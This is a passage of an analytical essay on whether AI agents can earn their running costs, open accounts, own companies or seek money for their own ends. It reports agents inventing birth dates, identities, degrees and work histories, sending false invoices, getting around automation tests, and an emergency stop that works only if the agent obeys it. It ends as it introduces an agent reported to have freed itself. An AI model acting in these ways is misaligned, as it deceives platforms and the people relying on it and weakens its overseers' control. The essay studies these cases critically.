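Donations and memecoin gains are a poor guide to whether many agents could cover their running costs. People gave money to Truth Terminal because it was strange and famous, and a thousand similar bots would compete for much the same attention. Memecoin buyers hope to resell at a higher price, so income from memecoins depends on a continuing supply of new buyers. A customer who needs a document translated has a reason to pay even if the agent isn't unusual, and may need another translation next month.

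One way to tell these kinds of income apart is to ask whether the buyer would have paid an ordinary seller the same price. Truth Terminal's gifts and Spore.fun's coins clearly fail this test. Sami's $50 job might pass, if the client was independent and simply needed the bot. The $5 sale of *Living AI: 20 Essays* is harder to classify, because much of the book's appeal was probably that an AI had written it. Sami has also asked readers to buy its essays to keep it running, so some future purchases may really be donations.

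Even as an ordinary business, the essays would need far more readers. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (2026) reports that Sami had written 295 of them by July 14. If Sami's $15 allowance continued until then, it had spent about $1,590 in total, or $5.39 per essay. A volume of 20 essays cost about $108 to produce and sells for $5, so it needs 22 buyers to cover its costs. This estimate counts all of Sami's spending as essay costs, although Sami also built tools and a game. By August, Sami was offering three volumes.

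Popularity does not guarantee sales either. *Day 58 The Gap*, a log published by hlteoh37, describes a group of agents that had rejected 31 ideas in 58 days without finding one that worked. In one 13-day trial, a software tool reached 80.9% adoption but brought in no money. The group then made a rule against building more free tools. An agent can make something people use and still run out of money, because it has to pay for hosting even if its users pay nothing.

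### What a public ledger should show

OpenLife could settle much of this by publishing its accounts. The team already logs the agents' budgets, so it could release a ledger of every payment over six months, with the date, the product and whether the payer had any connection with the project. The ledger would list gifts, coin trading and sales to customers separately. It would also show the full cost of models, servers, fees and failed attempts, and every hour that people spent helping.

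At some point, the team would also have to stop the allowance. An agent that costs $15 a day needs about $2,745 to last six months, or 549 sales of a $5 book. That many sales to unconnected buyers would be hard to attribute to luck. The ledger should also count repeat customers, because they are less likely to be paying only for the novelty.

If the ledger continued while falling model prices cut the agent's costs, it would also show whether the agent could keep its own prices up.

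## Can an agent open accounts and own a company without a person?

OpenLife's researchers created accounts for Sami, but two publishing platforms still suspended it. An agent working alone would have to complete every sign-up itself, and its earnings would need a legally recognised owner. It would face these barriers in roughly this order: sign-up forms, tests for automation, platform rules, bank identity checks, company registration and getting a tax number. Skill can help an agent get past the early barriers, but the later ones require the name of a living person, however capable the model is.

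### Sign-up forms

An ordinary sign-up form has fields for a name, an email address and a date of birth, and a box for agreeing to the site's terms. Websites request the date of birth mainly because US law limits the data they may collect from children under 13, and because minors can usually back out of contracts. An agent can easily fill in the form, but it has no real date of birth to enter.

The three models in Make Me a Million-Bench dealt with sign-ups differently. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, calling it "a false statement about identity", and GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. Neon needed less human help than the other two, perhaps partly because it would make up an answer. A handful of incidents from a 77-hour trial is weak evidence of how each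 model usually behaves.

Fable stopped at the birth date because it was honest, so a more capable model with the same scruples would stop there too. A website could solve the problem by asking who is responsible for the agent, but it has little reason to do so if its rules forbid automated sign-ups. Anon's *Why agent signups constitute ToS violations* (2026) claims that every major provider of online business software forbids them, to prevent spam and fraud. Anon has a commercial interest in the subject and "every" is probably too strong, but such rules are common. They also apply to an agent that signs up on behalf of a paying customer.

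Astra's refusal may have been more cautious than the law requires. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract for the person who uses it, even if no human looked at the terms. If Astra had clicked "I agree", the contract would most likely have bound the business or Andon Labs. Astra may still have been right to check whether Andon Labs wanted that. The act doesn't help an agent with no person or company behind it, because the contract would have nobody to bind.

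### Tests for automation

Many sites also test whether a visitor is human. Qu and colleagues mention codes that the visitor has to scan and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

The launch of a new version of Digg, a link-sharing site, shows why such tests exist. Rogelberg (2026) quotes the company as saying that sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts arrived within hours. Spammers had noticed that links from Digg still carried a lot of weight in Google's search results. The company had expected bots, but not on that scale or at that speed.

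Such tests stopped both Saul, the agent that promoted an app for Bottleneck Labs, and the agent that emailed Bruce Schneier. Both had their operators' permission to try, but not permission from the websites' owners.

Tests that block automated users keep out an agent that sells honest translations as well as one that sends false invoices. Most sites will accept that, since nearly all of their genuine customers are people. If models become good enough at the puzzles to make them useless, sites will probably rely more on phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents. Progress in AI could then leave an agent without a person no better off, because it would need a legal identity instead of skill at puzzles.

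### LinkedIn, eBay and Amazon

Agents that do get accounts often lose them. The agents at HurumoAI, Evan Ratliff's start-up, had email addresses and phone numbers, and Ratliff told them to create LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn, whose terms do not allow bots, soon banned all of them except Kyle, the chief executive, he recalls in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. Kyle wrote posts in the style of a start-up founder and gained more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most of them knew Kyle was an AI.

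LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Ratliff and Kyle to talk to its staff about AI agents. More than 500 employees attended by video, and LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. The timing suggests that the ban resulted more from Kyle becoming well known inside the company than from any automatic test, although this is a single case described by someone involved.

According to Ratliff, LinkedIn objected to "inauthentic engagement". He replied that many human users already have AI write their posts. But a profile also contains claims about a person's past. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that Kyle invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. When an agent at HurumoAI made something up, the invention stayed in its memory and the agent later repeated it as fact. An employer or investor who relies on profiles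 has good reason to want someone who can be held accountable for those claims.

Being open about an agent's nature does not seem to help on LinkedIn. Marketeam, a company that offers AI agents as marketing staff, complained in an open letter that LinkedIn had removed profiles clearly labelled as AI agents, under its rule that members must be real people. The complaint is plausible, because that rule excludes agents even when they are clearly labelled. Marketeam also said that one of its agents got interviews at nearly twice the rate of human applicants, but the company has a commercial interest in that figure.

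Wikipedia's volunteers have faced the same problem. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote and edited articles until editors caught and banned it. The agent then wrote several blog posts protesting that it had chosen the subjects itself and cited verifiable sources.

eBay bans AI agents by default but can make exceptions. Its user agreement had already prohibited robots and "other automated means" without permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* reproduces the new wording, in force since February 2026, which names buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review. The ban covers access "for any purpose", so it also applies to agents that sell. According to CX Network, eBay says its rules keep interactions predictable and let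 it apply safeguards and usage limits. Instructions on eBay's shopping-cart pages make an exception for Google's shopping bot. A large company can negotiate such an exception for its agent, but an agent with no owner has nobody to do this on its behalf.

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

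Amazon also has a commercial reason to want people to do their own shopping. It complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Perplexity, an AI search company that Amazon is suing over a similar agent, said agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Platforms that depend on advertising may therefore resist even agents that are honest, competent and openly labelled.

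### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test so far of whether a platform can use the courts to keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that the assistant's access violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

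On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban, in the first ruling by a federal appeals court on agents' access to platforms. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the reasoning. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. Comet's assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judges describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

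An agent acting alone could not rely on this ruling, because the ruling depends on having a user. If an agent ran on a rented server and decided by itself to shop at Amazon, no customer would be sitting at a browser. A court might then treat whoever launched the agent or rented the server as the person who accessed the site. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether more autonomy or a different technical design would change the result.

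The court also noted that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract, and losing such a case can be expensive. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an appeals court ruling on the hacking law, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it. Contract law works against companies like hiQ and Perplexity because they have money and an address. It would be of little use against an agent with neither, so a platform would have to rely on blocking the agent.

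Amazon asked the appeals court to step in again and lost on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*), so it no longer has its court-ordered ban. Later that month it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the court. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, on December 1, the judge removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

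### Bank identity checks

A US bank must collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number from anyone who opens a personal account. When a company opens an account, a US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018 requires the bank to identify the people who own 25% or more of the company and at least one person with significant responsibility for running it. The rule is meant to stop criminals and people under sanctions from hiding behind company names. An applicant could not truthfully list an agent in any of these roles.

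The business trials never tested this barrier, because people set up the agents' accounts. Running Unattended calls this work "bank-side things an AI legally can't do".

The prepaid card that Running Unattended's owner supplied also reliably limits the agent. The business has an emergency switch, a file named STOP, but according to the agent's log, the switch works in the cloud only if the agent chooses to obey it. The binding limits are the card's balance and the narrow permissions on the agent's software keys. If a bank let an agent open its own account, the owner would lose the spending limit that the card provides.

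### Manfred and Aineko LLC

According to a claim from May 2026, an agent called Manfred formed a company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio and obtained a US tax number for it. Manfred and Aineko are also the names of a man and his robotic cat in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which the man sets up companies that run themselves. The claim could mean that the agent filled in the forms, that it filed them without help, or that it owns the company, and the law treats these very differently.

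Forming a limited liability company (LLC) in Ohio takes a short document called articles of organization and a fee of about $99. The state requires little because the filing is meant to create a public record of the company and an address where people can serve legal papers. The articles need not list the owners, but at least one legal person must sign them. A statutory agent, who is an Ohio resident or a company with an address there, must also agree to accept legal papers. An AI agent could prepare the paperwork, but if it typed a name in the signature box, the signature would count only as that of the person or company it was acting for.

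A tax number is harder to get without a human. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues employer identification numbers to match businesses to their tax returns. The application must name a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls the business, and give that person's own taxpayer number. Since 2019, the IRS has accepted only humans in this role, except for government bodies. It does not accept a nominee, meaning someone who lends their name to set up the company. If the responsible party changes, the company has 60 days to tell the IRS.

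If Aineko LLC has a valid tax number, the application lists a person's name and taxpayer number. The company's tax number is therefore good evidence that a human was involved in the company, but it doesn't show that Manfred owned it. An agent may well have filled in the application, but that would only have automated the paperwork. If nobody controlled Manfred, the application named the wrong person as controlling the company, and the tax number would have been obtained with a false statement.

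Three documents would show what happened. The articles are public, so anyone can look up who signed them and who agreed to be statutory agent. The tax application is confidential, but the responsible party could publish it with the taxpayer number removed. The operating agreement, a private contract that sets out who owns the LLC and how it is run, would show whether it has a human owner. A log of Manfred's actions could show how much of the work the agent did, but not who owns the company.

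### Access through a person or company

Agents have several lawful ways to shop and pay, most of which link the agent to someone who has passed the checks. Meta's Muse uses its user's accounts. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Dots, which opened in December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month, browse, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. If a Dot orders the wrong coffee machine, the shop will expect the customer to pay. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a customer who gave an agent permission to shop may struggle to argue that its purchases were unauthorised.

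Bank accounts and cards for agents follow the same pattern. The provider checks the identity of a person or company and opens the account in that customer's name. The agent then gets a card number or a software key, usually with a spending limit. The money belongs to the customer, even if the account is described as the agent's.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for proving that a user approved a purchase. The user signs a digital statement called a mandate, so an agent without a user would have nobody to sign one. In the mandate, the user can approve specific goods at a specific price or set conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200. The agent presents the mandate when it pays, and the records can later help a bank decide whether the agent broke its instructions or the user changed their mind.

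The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, comes closest to letting an agent pay without a person. It revives an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". When an agent requests a paid file or service, the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a payment signed from a crypto wallet, and the server checks the payment and delivers. The agent does not need an account with the seller.

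| Arrangement | What the agent uses | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Muse and Dots | The user's own accounts | The user for purchases, and possibly the developer for faults |
| Agent card or bank account | A limited card or key | The customer whose identity the provider checked |
| AP2 | A mandate signed by the user | The user within the mandate; outside it, the parties may dispute who pays |
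| x402 | A crypto wallet | Whoever controls the wallet, if anyone can find them |

The last arrangement suits small, non-refundable purchases, such as a page of data for a cent, because the buyer loses little if the data is wrong. For a $2,000 order, most buyers want a refund policy and most sellers want to know whom to pursue if something goes wrong. Sellers who accept x402 may also check customers by other means. With x402, an unowned agent can therefore buy computing more easily than it can find customers who will trust it with large jobs.

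### Identification for agents and proof of being human

Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself suggests one possible reform, which is for agents to identify themselves to websites. Browsers normally send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Such a label would still be weak evidence, because nothing in it proves that it is true.

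Stronger proposals use digital signatures. The company behind an agent registers a key, the agent signs each request with it, and the website checks the signature. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving AI systems identifiers linked to information about each system, such as its past incidents. The "Know Your Agent" checks described earlier would add the name of the legal person behind the agent. A shop could then accept agents from firms that pay for damage and refuse the rest.

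Identification currently helps platforms block agents, so a developer who expects Amazon to refuse any labelled agent has little reason to label one. The proposals would work better if platforms offered something in return, such as higher usage limits or a page designed for agents. eBay's exception for Google shows that a platform can admit a known bot while banning unknown ones. An agent without an owner could also sign its requests, but the signature would only show that they all came from the same source, and the shop would still have nobody to sue.

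Other proposals would let people prove that they are human. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues suggested "personhood credentials" in 2024. A trusted body, such as a government, would check that each applicant is a real person and issue them a limited number of credentials. The holder could prove to a website that they are human without revealing their name, and different websites could not link the holder's accounts. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that each person is unique.

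Credentials would be most effective against operators who need many accounts. In the earlier example of a promotional campaign, an operator with 1,500 automated accounts collected $7,500. If each account required a different person who wanted at least $20, the operator would have to pay at least $30,000 and would lose money. Credentials would be much less effective against an agent that needs one account, because it would need only one willing person. Ordinary users could also lose access to much of the internet if the issuer made a mistake or refused them a credential.

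Qu and colleagues favour measures of this kind, which change the places where agents operate instead of regulating agents directly. They suggest distinguishing humans from machines in sensitive settings, adding costs to fully automated participation, and watching for unusual patterns in how software rents computing. The last may be the most useful against an agent that copies itself, since each new copy needs a server even if it never opens an account on LinkedIn.

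### A company with no members

The law requires a legal person, which need not be human. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that an ordinary LLC could therefore give software most of the practical benefits of personhood. In his scenario, somebody forms an LLC as its only member (the legal term for an owner). The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The member then leaves, and the agreement provides for the company to continue. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program controls it without being a legal person itself.

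Much depends on whether an LLC can continue after its last member leaves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted with changes, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace, because it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement may not change. He suggests that if a state required a member, two LLCs could own each other.

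Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that companies with no human controller would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people, because the threat of prison does not deter a program. A company would also give the program a name to trade under and hide the fact that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. States compete for the fees companies pay, a company can move to a place with looser rules, and officials often do not know who controls the companies they register.

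The last of these points has become stronger in the United States. A federal law that was starting to take effect would have made most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, rejected Bayern's reading in 2018. He argued that legislators wrote the LLC statutes for businesses with owners, and that courts would not let a gap in the wording produce a result that nobody intended. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts generally apply business statutes as written and that unfamiliar results do not make a reading wrong. Bayern's argument about the wording of the model act seems stronger, but Scherer may well be right about how judges would rule. A judge faced with an ownerless company that had defrauded people would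 have a strong incentive to find that it had dissolved, or that its founder still controlled it.

Another reply to LoPucki's warning is that criminals can already hide behind shell companies run by people, so a fraudster would gain little by giving up control of the money to a program. The ownerless company would matter mostly to founders who wanted to leave no one in charge, a much smaller group than people who want to commit fraud.

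Even if Bayern is right, the company would still face the other barriers. Its bank would want the name of a person who runs it, and its founder could not truthfully give one after leaving. If the founder was the responsible party on its tax records, the company would have 60 days to name a replacement. It could keep its existing accounts until someone noticed that the founder had left, or trade only in cryptocurrency. An ownerless LLC might therefore be a valid legal person but nearly useless for selling a $39 guide to people who pay by card. Two companies that owned each other would have the same problem, because the bank and the IRS look for a human being behind the companies.

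### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have explicitly ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws are part of a wider dispute over campaigns to give rivers and animals legal rights, so legislators were probably not thinking mainly about AI agents holding bank accounts.

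These laws would stop an agent from claiming to own property in its own name. It is less clear that they answer Bayern, because in his scenario the legal person is the LLC, and states have long recognised companies as persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have addressed his scenario more directly by barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. It would also have declared them nonsentient and barred them from owning property. A ban on holding those company roles would matter more to something like Aineko LLC than a general statement that software is not a person.

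If the law denies agents personhood, it still has to decide who pays for the damage they do. So far, courts have looked to the people and companies involved. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. This approach works if there is a developer who can be sued. It is harder to apply if an agent has spent years changing its own methods and copying itself, because the harm is then less closely linked to any one person's decision.

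Qu and colleagues therefore propose a limited form of legal personality. A court could sue, fine or restrain the agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to pay for damage. The agent would have no human-like rights. They are wary of full personhood because it would let someone launch a harmful agent and leave it to take the blame. So they would let courts seize the agent's funds but also keep people liable, especially those who had left out required safeguards.

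Seizing an agent's funds can recover only what the agent has. Sami earned $5 from its book, which would compensate for very little harm. Insurance helps, but it adds to running costs. An insurer that expected to pay out $500 a year would have to charge at least $1.37 a day, a substantial addition to a budget of $15. Some agents that barely cover their costs would then fail, which would be reasonable if the premium reflected harm that other people currently pay for.

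Qu and colleagues also rely on the premise that crypto wallets cannot be disabled on the blockchain, which partly conflicts with a plan to seize what is in them. The plan could still work in part, because the companies that issue the most widely used digital dollars can freeze them at a particular address, and exchanges can hold money that passes through them. But there is no company that a court could order to freeze bitcoin held in an agent's own wallet. The proposal is therefore stronger against agents that use ordinary financial services than against those built to avoid control.

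Access to a bank account and enforceable contracts might be reason enough to register an AI agent that runs an honest business, but the operator of that business could already get both by forming and owning a company. Limited legal personality may be most useful for agents whose owners have died or disappeared. A court could then appoint someone to wind down the agent's business and pay its debts, as it does for an insolvent company.

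### Acting without a person and owning without one

An agent can hold a crypto wallet, buy some services and sometimes keep an account until a platform notices it. To measure how far agents can get, a group of websites, payment firms and hosts could take part in a trial with 100 agents, each with $300 and no human help after the launch. The agents would follow the sites' normal rules and would not pretend to be people. The organisers could record where each agent stopped and how many accounts were still open after 90 days. If nearly all the agents stopped at the first form, better commercial skill would do little to help agents support themselves. If many kept their accounts and customers for months, a sponsor would seem much less necessary.

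Courts and legislatures decide whether an agent can own anything, however many accounts it opens. An agent that has controlled a wallet for five years still has no recognised title to the money, and if it keeps running after its operator dies, the heirs may have a better claim. A dispute over such a wallet would test this. So would a case in which a customer refused to pay an LLC with no members, arguing that the company no longer existed. If a court enforced the contract, Bayern's argument would have passed its first serious test. A legislature could rule out such companies sooner by requiring every company to name a living person who controls it and dissolving those that fail to do so within a fixed time.

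## Would an agent earn money for its own ends?

In nearly every trial described so far, an agent tried to earn money because somebody had asked it to. People worry most about agents seeking money for their own purposes. An agent could seek money for at least four reasons, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Four reasons to seek money

The simplest reason for an agent to earn money is that an operator asked it to. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as they could, so even Qwen's false invoices served a goal set by a person.

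Money may also help an agent with another task. Axios' *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026) describes an agent that Dan Botero, an engineer at Anon, built as an experiment. Botero suggested that it try to get a government job. It needed a web address for this, so he lent it the money on a virtual card and asked it to pay him back. In one week the agent applied to 278 jobs, two start-up accelerators and two hackathons. It also tried to form a company and asked Botero for his Social Security number, which he refused to give. A supplement company let it try out as a copywriter but rejected its writing as too obviously AI.

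Three days later, Axios wrote that this agent had "decided without prompting to find a job". That is misleading, because Botero had suggested a job and asked for repayment. But nobody had asked for a search on that scale, which was far out of proportion to the price of a web address.

An agent may also seek money because training gave it an aim its developers did not intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Similarly, an agent trained on thousands of business simulations that scored its final bank balance might keep accumulating money in jobs where nobody wanted it to.

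Finally, agents that earn money may outlast agents that don't, whatever their goals. Over time, most of the agents still running would then be earners, even if none of them had planned to survive.

One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would make the agent stop:

| Why the agent seeks money | What should end it |
|---|---|
| An operator asked for it | A new instruction |
| Money helps with another task | Finishing or cancelling the task, or giving the agent the money |
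| Training left an unintended aim | Retraining, since a new instruction may not be enough |
| Agents that earn last longer | Cutting off income or hosting for the whole population, since stopping one agent changes little |

An aim clearly counts as an agent's own only if no one intended the agent to have it. An agent that earns money to finish an assigned task is still working on its operator's task, even though it may do things the operator would hate.

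### The instrumental argument

The best-known reason to expect agents to seek money without instructions comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argues that even a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot tries to do whatever lets it play and win more chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, without regard for anyone else's safety.

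The argument does not depend on how the robot works or on its goal being chess. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. He did not list money, but it can buy most of these resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in a more general form in 2012, now called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Getting money seems an obvious example of such a goal.

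Thorstad objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what else it cares about and how much, as well as what would be useful to it. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

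This objection is good, but it works only if the agent has something like Thorstad's scruples. Omohundro defined the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so an agent trained to respect the law is not a counterexample. The disagreement is largely about how well that training works.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. He models an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value according to its own goals and beliefs, and asks what it would probably do if its goals were random. He concludes that power is in some sense a convergent goal, but that this often predicts little, because we can't rank many of an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing what it wants the power for. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute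 or nearly absolute power.

A few hundred dollars in a wallet would not give an agent anything close to absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the instrumental argument could be a serious reason to worry about a far more capable system and still be very little help in predicting whether an agent fixing code in 2027 would open a shop on the side.

Even if the argument shows that an agent would want resources, it also predicts earning only if that is the agent's best way to get what it needs. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench took in about 23 cents for every dollar they spent. At that rate, an agent that wanted $100 for its task would have to spend about $435 to get it, not counting the cost of its model. A sensible agent would ask its operator for the money, as Botero's agent in effect did, or do without. A less scrupulous agent would take the resources from someone else.

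If the argument is right, agents will therefore earn money more often as they get better at business. But it applies only if the task lasts long enough for the money to be useful and the sponsor has not already provided enough. Many jobs that people give agents today meet neither condition. Rebholz explains in *Rogue Agents* that the agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face overreached in pursuit of a test that people had assigned them.

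### The selection argument

Selection could leave mostly money-earning agents online, even if agents don't tend to seek money as a means to their other goals. Suppose people launch 1,000 agents, of which 50 earn enough to cover their costs and 950 depend on sponsors. Each month, 40% of the sponsored agents stop because somebody loses interest or a payment card expires, while only 10% of the earners stop, mostly because platforms ban them. After a year, about 14 earners and 2 sponsored agents would remain, even though no agent had copied itself or changed its behaviour.

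| | Sponsored agents | Earners | Earners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| After 6 months | 44 | 27 | 37% |
| After 12 months | 2 | 14 | 87% |

After a year, almost all the remaining agents are earners, though none of them had to want money or fear being shut down. But only 14 earners are left, down from 50. Selection alone raises the share of earners without adding new ones. To keep their numbers steady, each earner would have to pay for a new copy about every nine months. If a copy costs $300 to set up, that takes a surplus of about $33 a month.

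The example also assumes that people launch agents only once. If they launched another 1,000 with the same mix every month, the population would settle at about 2,375 sponsored agents and 500 earners, so earners would make up 17%. As long as people keep starting agents in large numbers, sponsored ones will probably remain the majority.

The selection argument requires some agents to cover their costs, and so far no public account shows one doing so by selling its work. The trait that lets an agent earn money must also last. An agent that earns money one month only because of one generous client has no such trait to pass on to its copies. Even in Spore.fun, where the rules required agents to fund themselves, survival depended mainly on which coins speculators bought.

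At present, people also do most of the selecting. An operator with ten agents will copy the one that sends back the most money and delete any that keep what they earn. This favours agents that earn for their owners over agents that earn for themselves. The pressure would reverse only for agents that no owner could delete, so the argument from selection is much stronger for the self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe than for ordinary ones.

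Competition might also make the surviving agents better at business. Omohundro argued that both markets and evolution push agents towards rational behaviour, because rivals exploit their mistakes, but he noted that this pressure acts only on weaknesses rivals are already exploiting. An agent that sold below cost would lose money, but competition would not necessarily lead it to hide money or resist shutdown.

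### Earn or die

A few people have tested what agents do when their survival depends on money. In *Asking agents to make money to survive* (Chopra, 2026), the agents worked in a simulated world with no access to the real internet. A second language model, GPT 5.6 Terra, made up the search results, web pages and emails they received.

Chopra told each agent to make money "by any means necessary" and deposit it in a bitcoin wallet. Every $100 would buy it another million tokens of model use, and if it ran out of tokens it would "DIE". One agent started with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million.

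Neither agent earned any money. The agent with 10,000 tokens kept calculating what it could try with the tokens it had left, and repeatedly reminded itself to stay lawful in spite of its instructions. Near the end it wrote, "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems". The agent with a million tokens searched much more widely. When a freelance site asked for its real identity, it invented a name, birth date, address and education. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job with work experience it could not support, and submitted five answers in the hope of a $10 tip. Nobody accepted the answers, and the agent was still looking for work when the run reached its limit of 50 turns.

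Two runs cannot show that a larger budget made the agent less honest, as Chopra acknowledges by calling the study exploratory. The same model can behave differently from one run to the next, and the agent with the small budget had far fewer chances to lie.

Both agents also concluded within a few turns that they were in a simulation. An agent that thinks it is playing a game may invent an identity it would not use on a real form, or act more honestly because it suspects someone is watching. Chopra added a statement that the world was real, but this made the agent in that run more suspicious.

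Even in a perfectly convincing world, the experiment would not have shown whether an agent would look for money unprompted, because the prompt supplied the goal, the threat and permission to use any means. The results are useful evidence of how agents respond to a reckless operator.

### Five dollars to spend

Researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, including Cesarano, Andersson and Martin Monperrus, offered eleven agents a prepaid card with $5 on it as a thank-you gift. The agents had no task and could use the card online however they wanted. *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, which reports the experiment, is partly a joke written for a humorous computer science conference, but the card and the money were real.

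Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity, one each to the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Doctors Without Borders. The agent that chose Wikimedia asked a human to fill in the payment form, so the donation took about 15 minutes of a researcher's time. That labour cost about $10 at local wages, for a $5 donation.

The refusals are weak evidence that agents have no use for money, because the reasons they gave were mostly about the card. One assumed that it was stolen, another advised the researchers to freeze it, and a third cited a rule against typing card details into websites. Claude Opus 4.6 did say that it had no personal desires and could not own things, but it also guessed that it was part of an experiment, because the researchers had started it in the folder that held their draft paper. These refusals show that developers have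 trained agents to be careful with strangers' credit cards, and an agent with a strong interest in money might have given the same answers.

The donations are also hard to interpret. The agent that chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had access to a profile of its user, a security researcher. It said the charity suited his field. With the profile switched off, the same kind of agent chose Doctors Without Borders. In both cases, it may have been guessing what a person would approve of. All three donations came from agents built on OpenAI's models, while all six agents built on other companies' models refused, so the split may reflect differences in how companies train their models.

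The experiment has two further problems as a test of whether agents seek money unprompted. The prompt included the words "please spend it", so saving the money was not really an option. Spending a gift is also very different from earning, since someone who gives away $5 may still work hard for a salary.

OpenLife came a little closer to an unprompted test because it let Sami and the other agents choose their own activities. But Sami knew that it had $600 and would stop when the money ran out, which gave it a strong reason to earn more.

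### What happened with ROME

The closest case to an agent seeking money for its own ends involves ROME, the agent from the Alibaba-affiliated team. According to news reports, it had freed itself and started a side business. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' long technical report, covers the incident in a few paragraphs.

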